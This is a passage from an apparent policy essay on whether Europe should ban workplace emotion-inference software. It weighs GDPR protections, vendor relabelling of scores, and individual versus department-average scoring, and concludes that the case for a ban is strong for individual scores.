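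Opponents can also argue that Europe doesn't need a wider ban, because the GDPR already makes individual mood scores hard to justify and forbids most guesses about union membership. The GDPR is also more flexible than a ban, since an authority can allow a careful department average and stop a careless one. But employees first have to find out about the scoring, and then someone has to weigh the employer's interests against theirs. A ban would remove the second step. The argument is also much weaker in countries without a comparable law.

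If a wider ban stopped employers from inferring anger from emails, vendors might simply relabel their scores as "engagement" or "flight risk". This is a good reason to doubt that a ban on inferring emotions alone would achieve much, and it supports a broader rule like the one in the Platform Work Directive, which isn't limited to emotions.

Models have improved quickly, and better ones would weaken the objection that scoring is inaccurate. But accuracy helps employees mainly when they want their employer to know how they feel, and in that case they can tell the employer themselves.

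On balance, the case for a ban is strong for scores attached to individual workers. Those scores are unreliable, they seem to discourage people from speaking openly, and employers have less intrusive ways to pursue most of their legitimate aims. The case is weaker for averages over large groups, because some errors cancel out and an employer may learn something useful about how it treats its staff. Even then, the software has to process everyone's messages, and employees have to trust that nobody will look at the individual scores.
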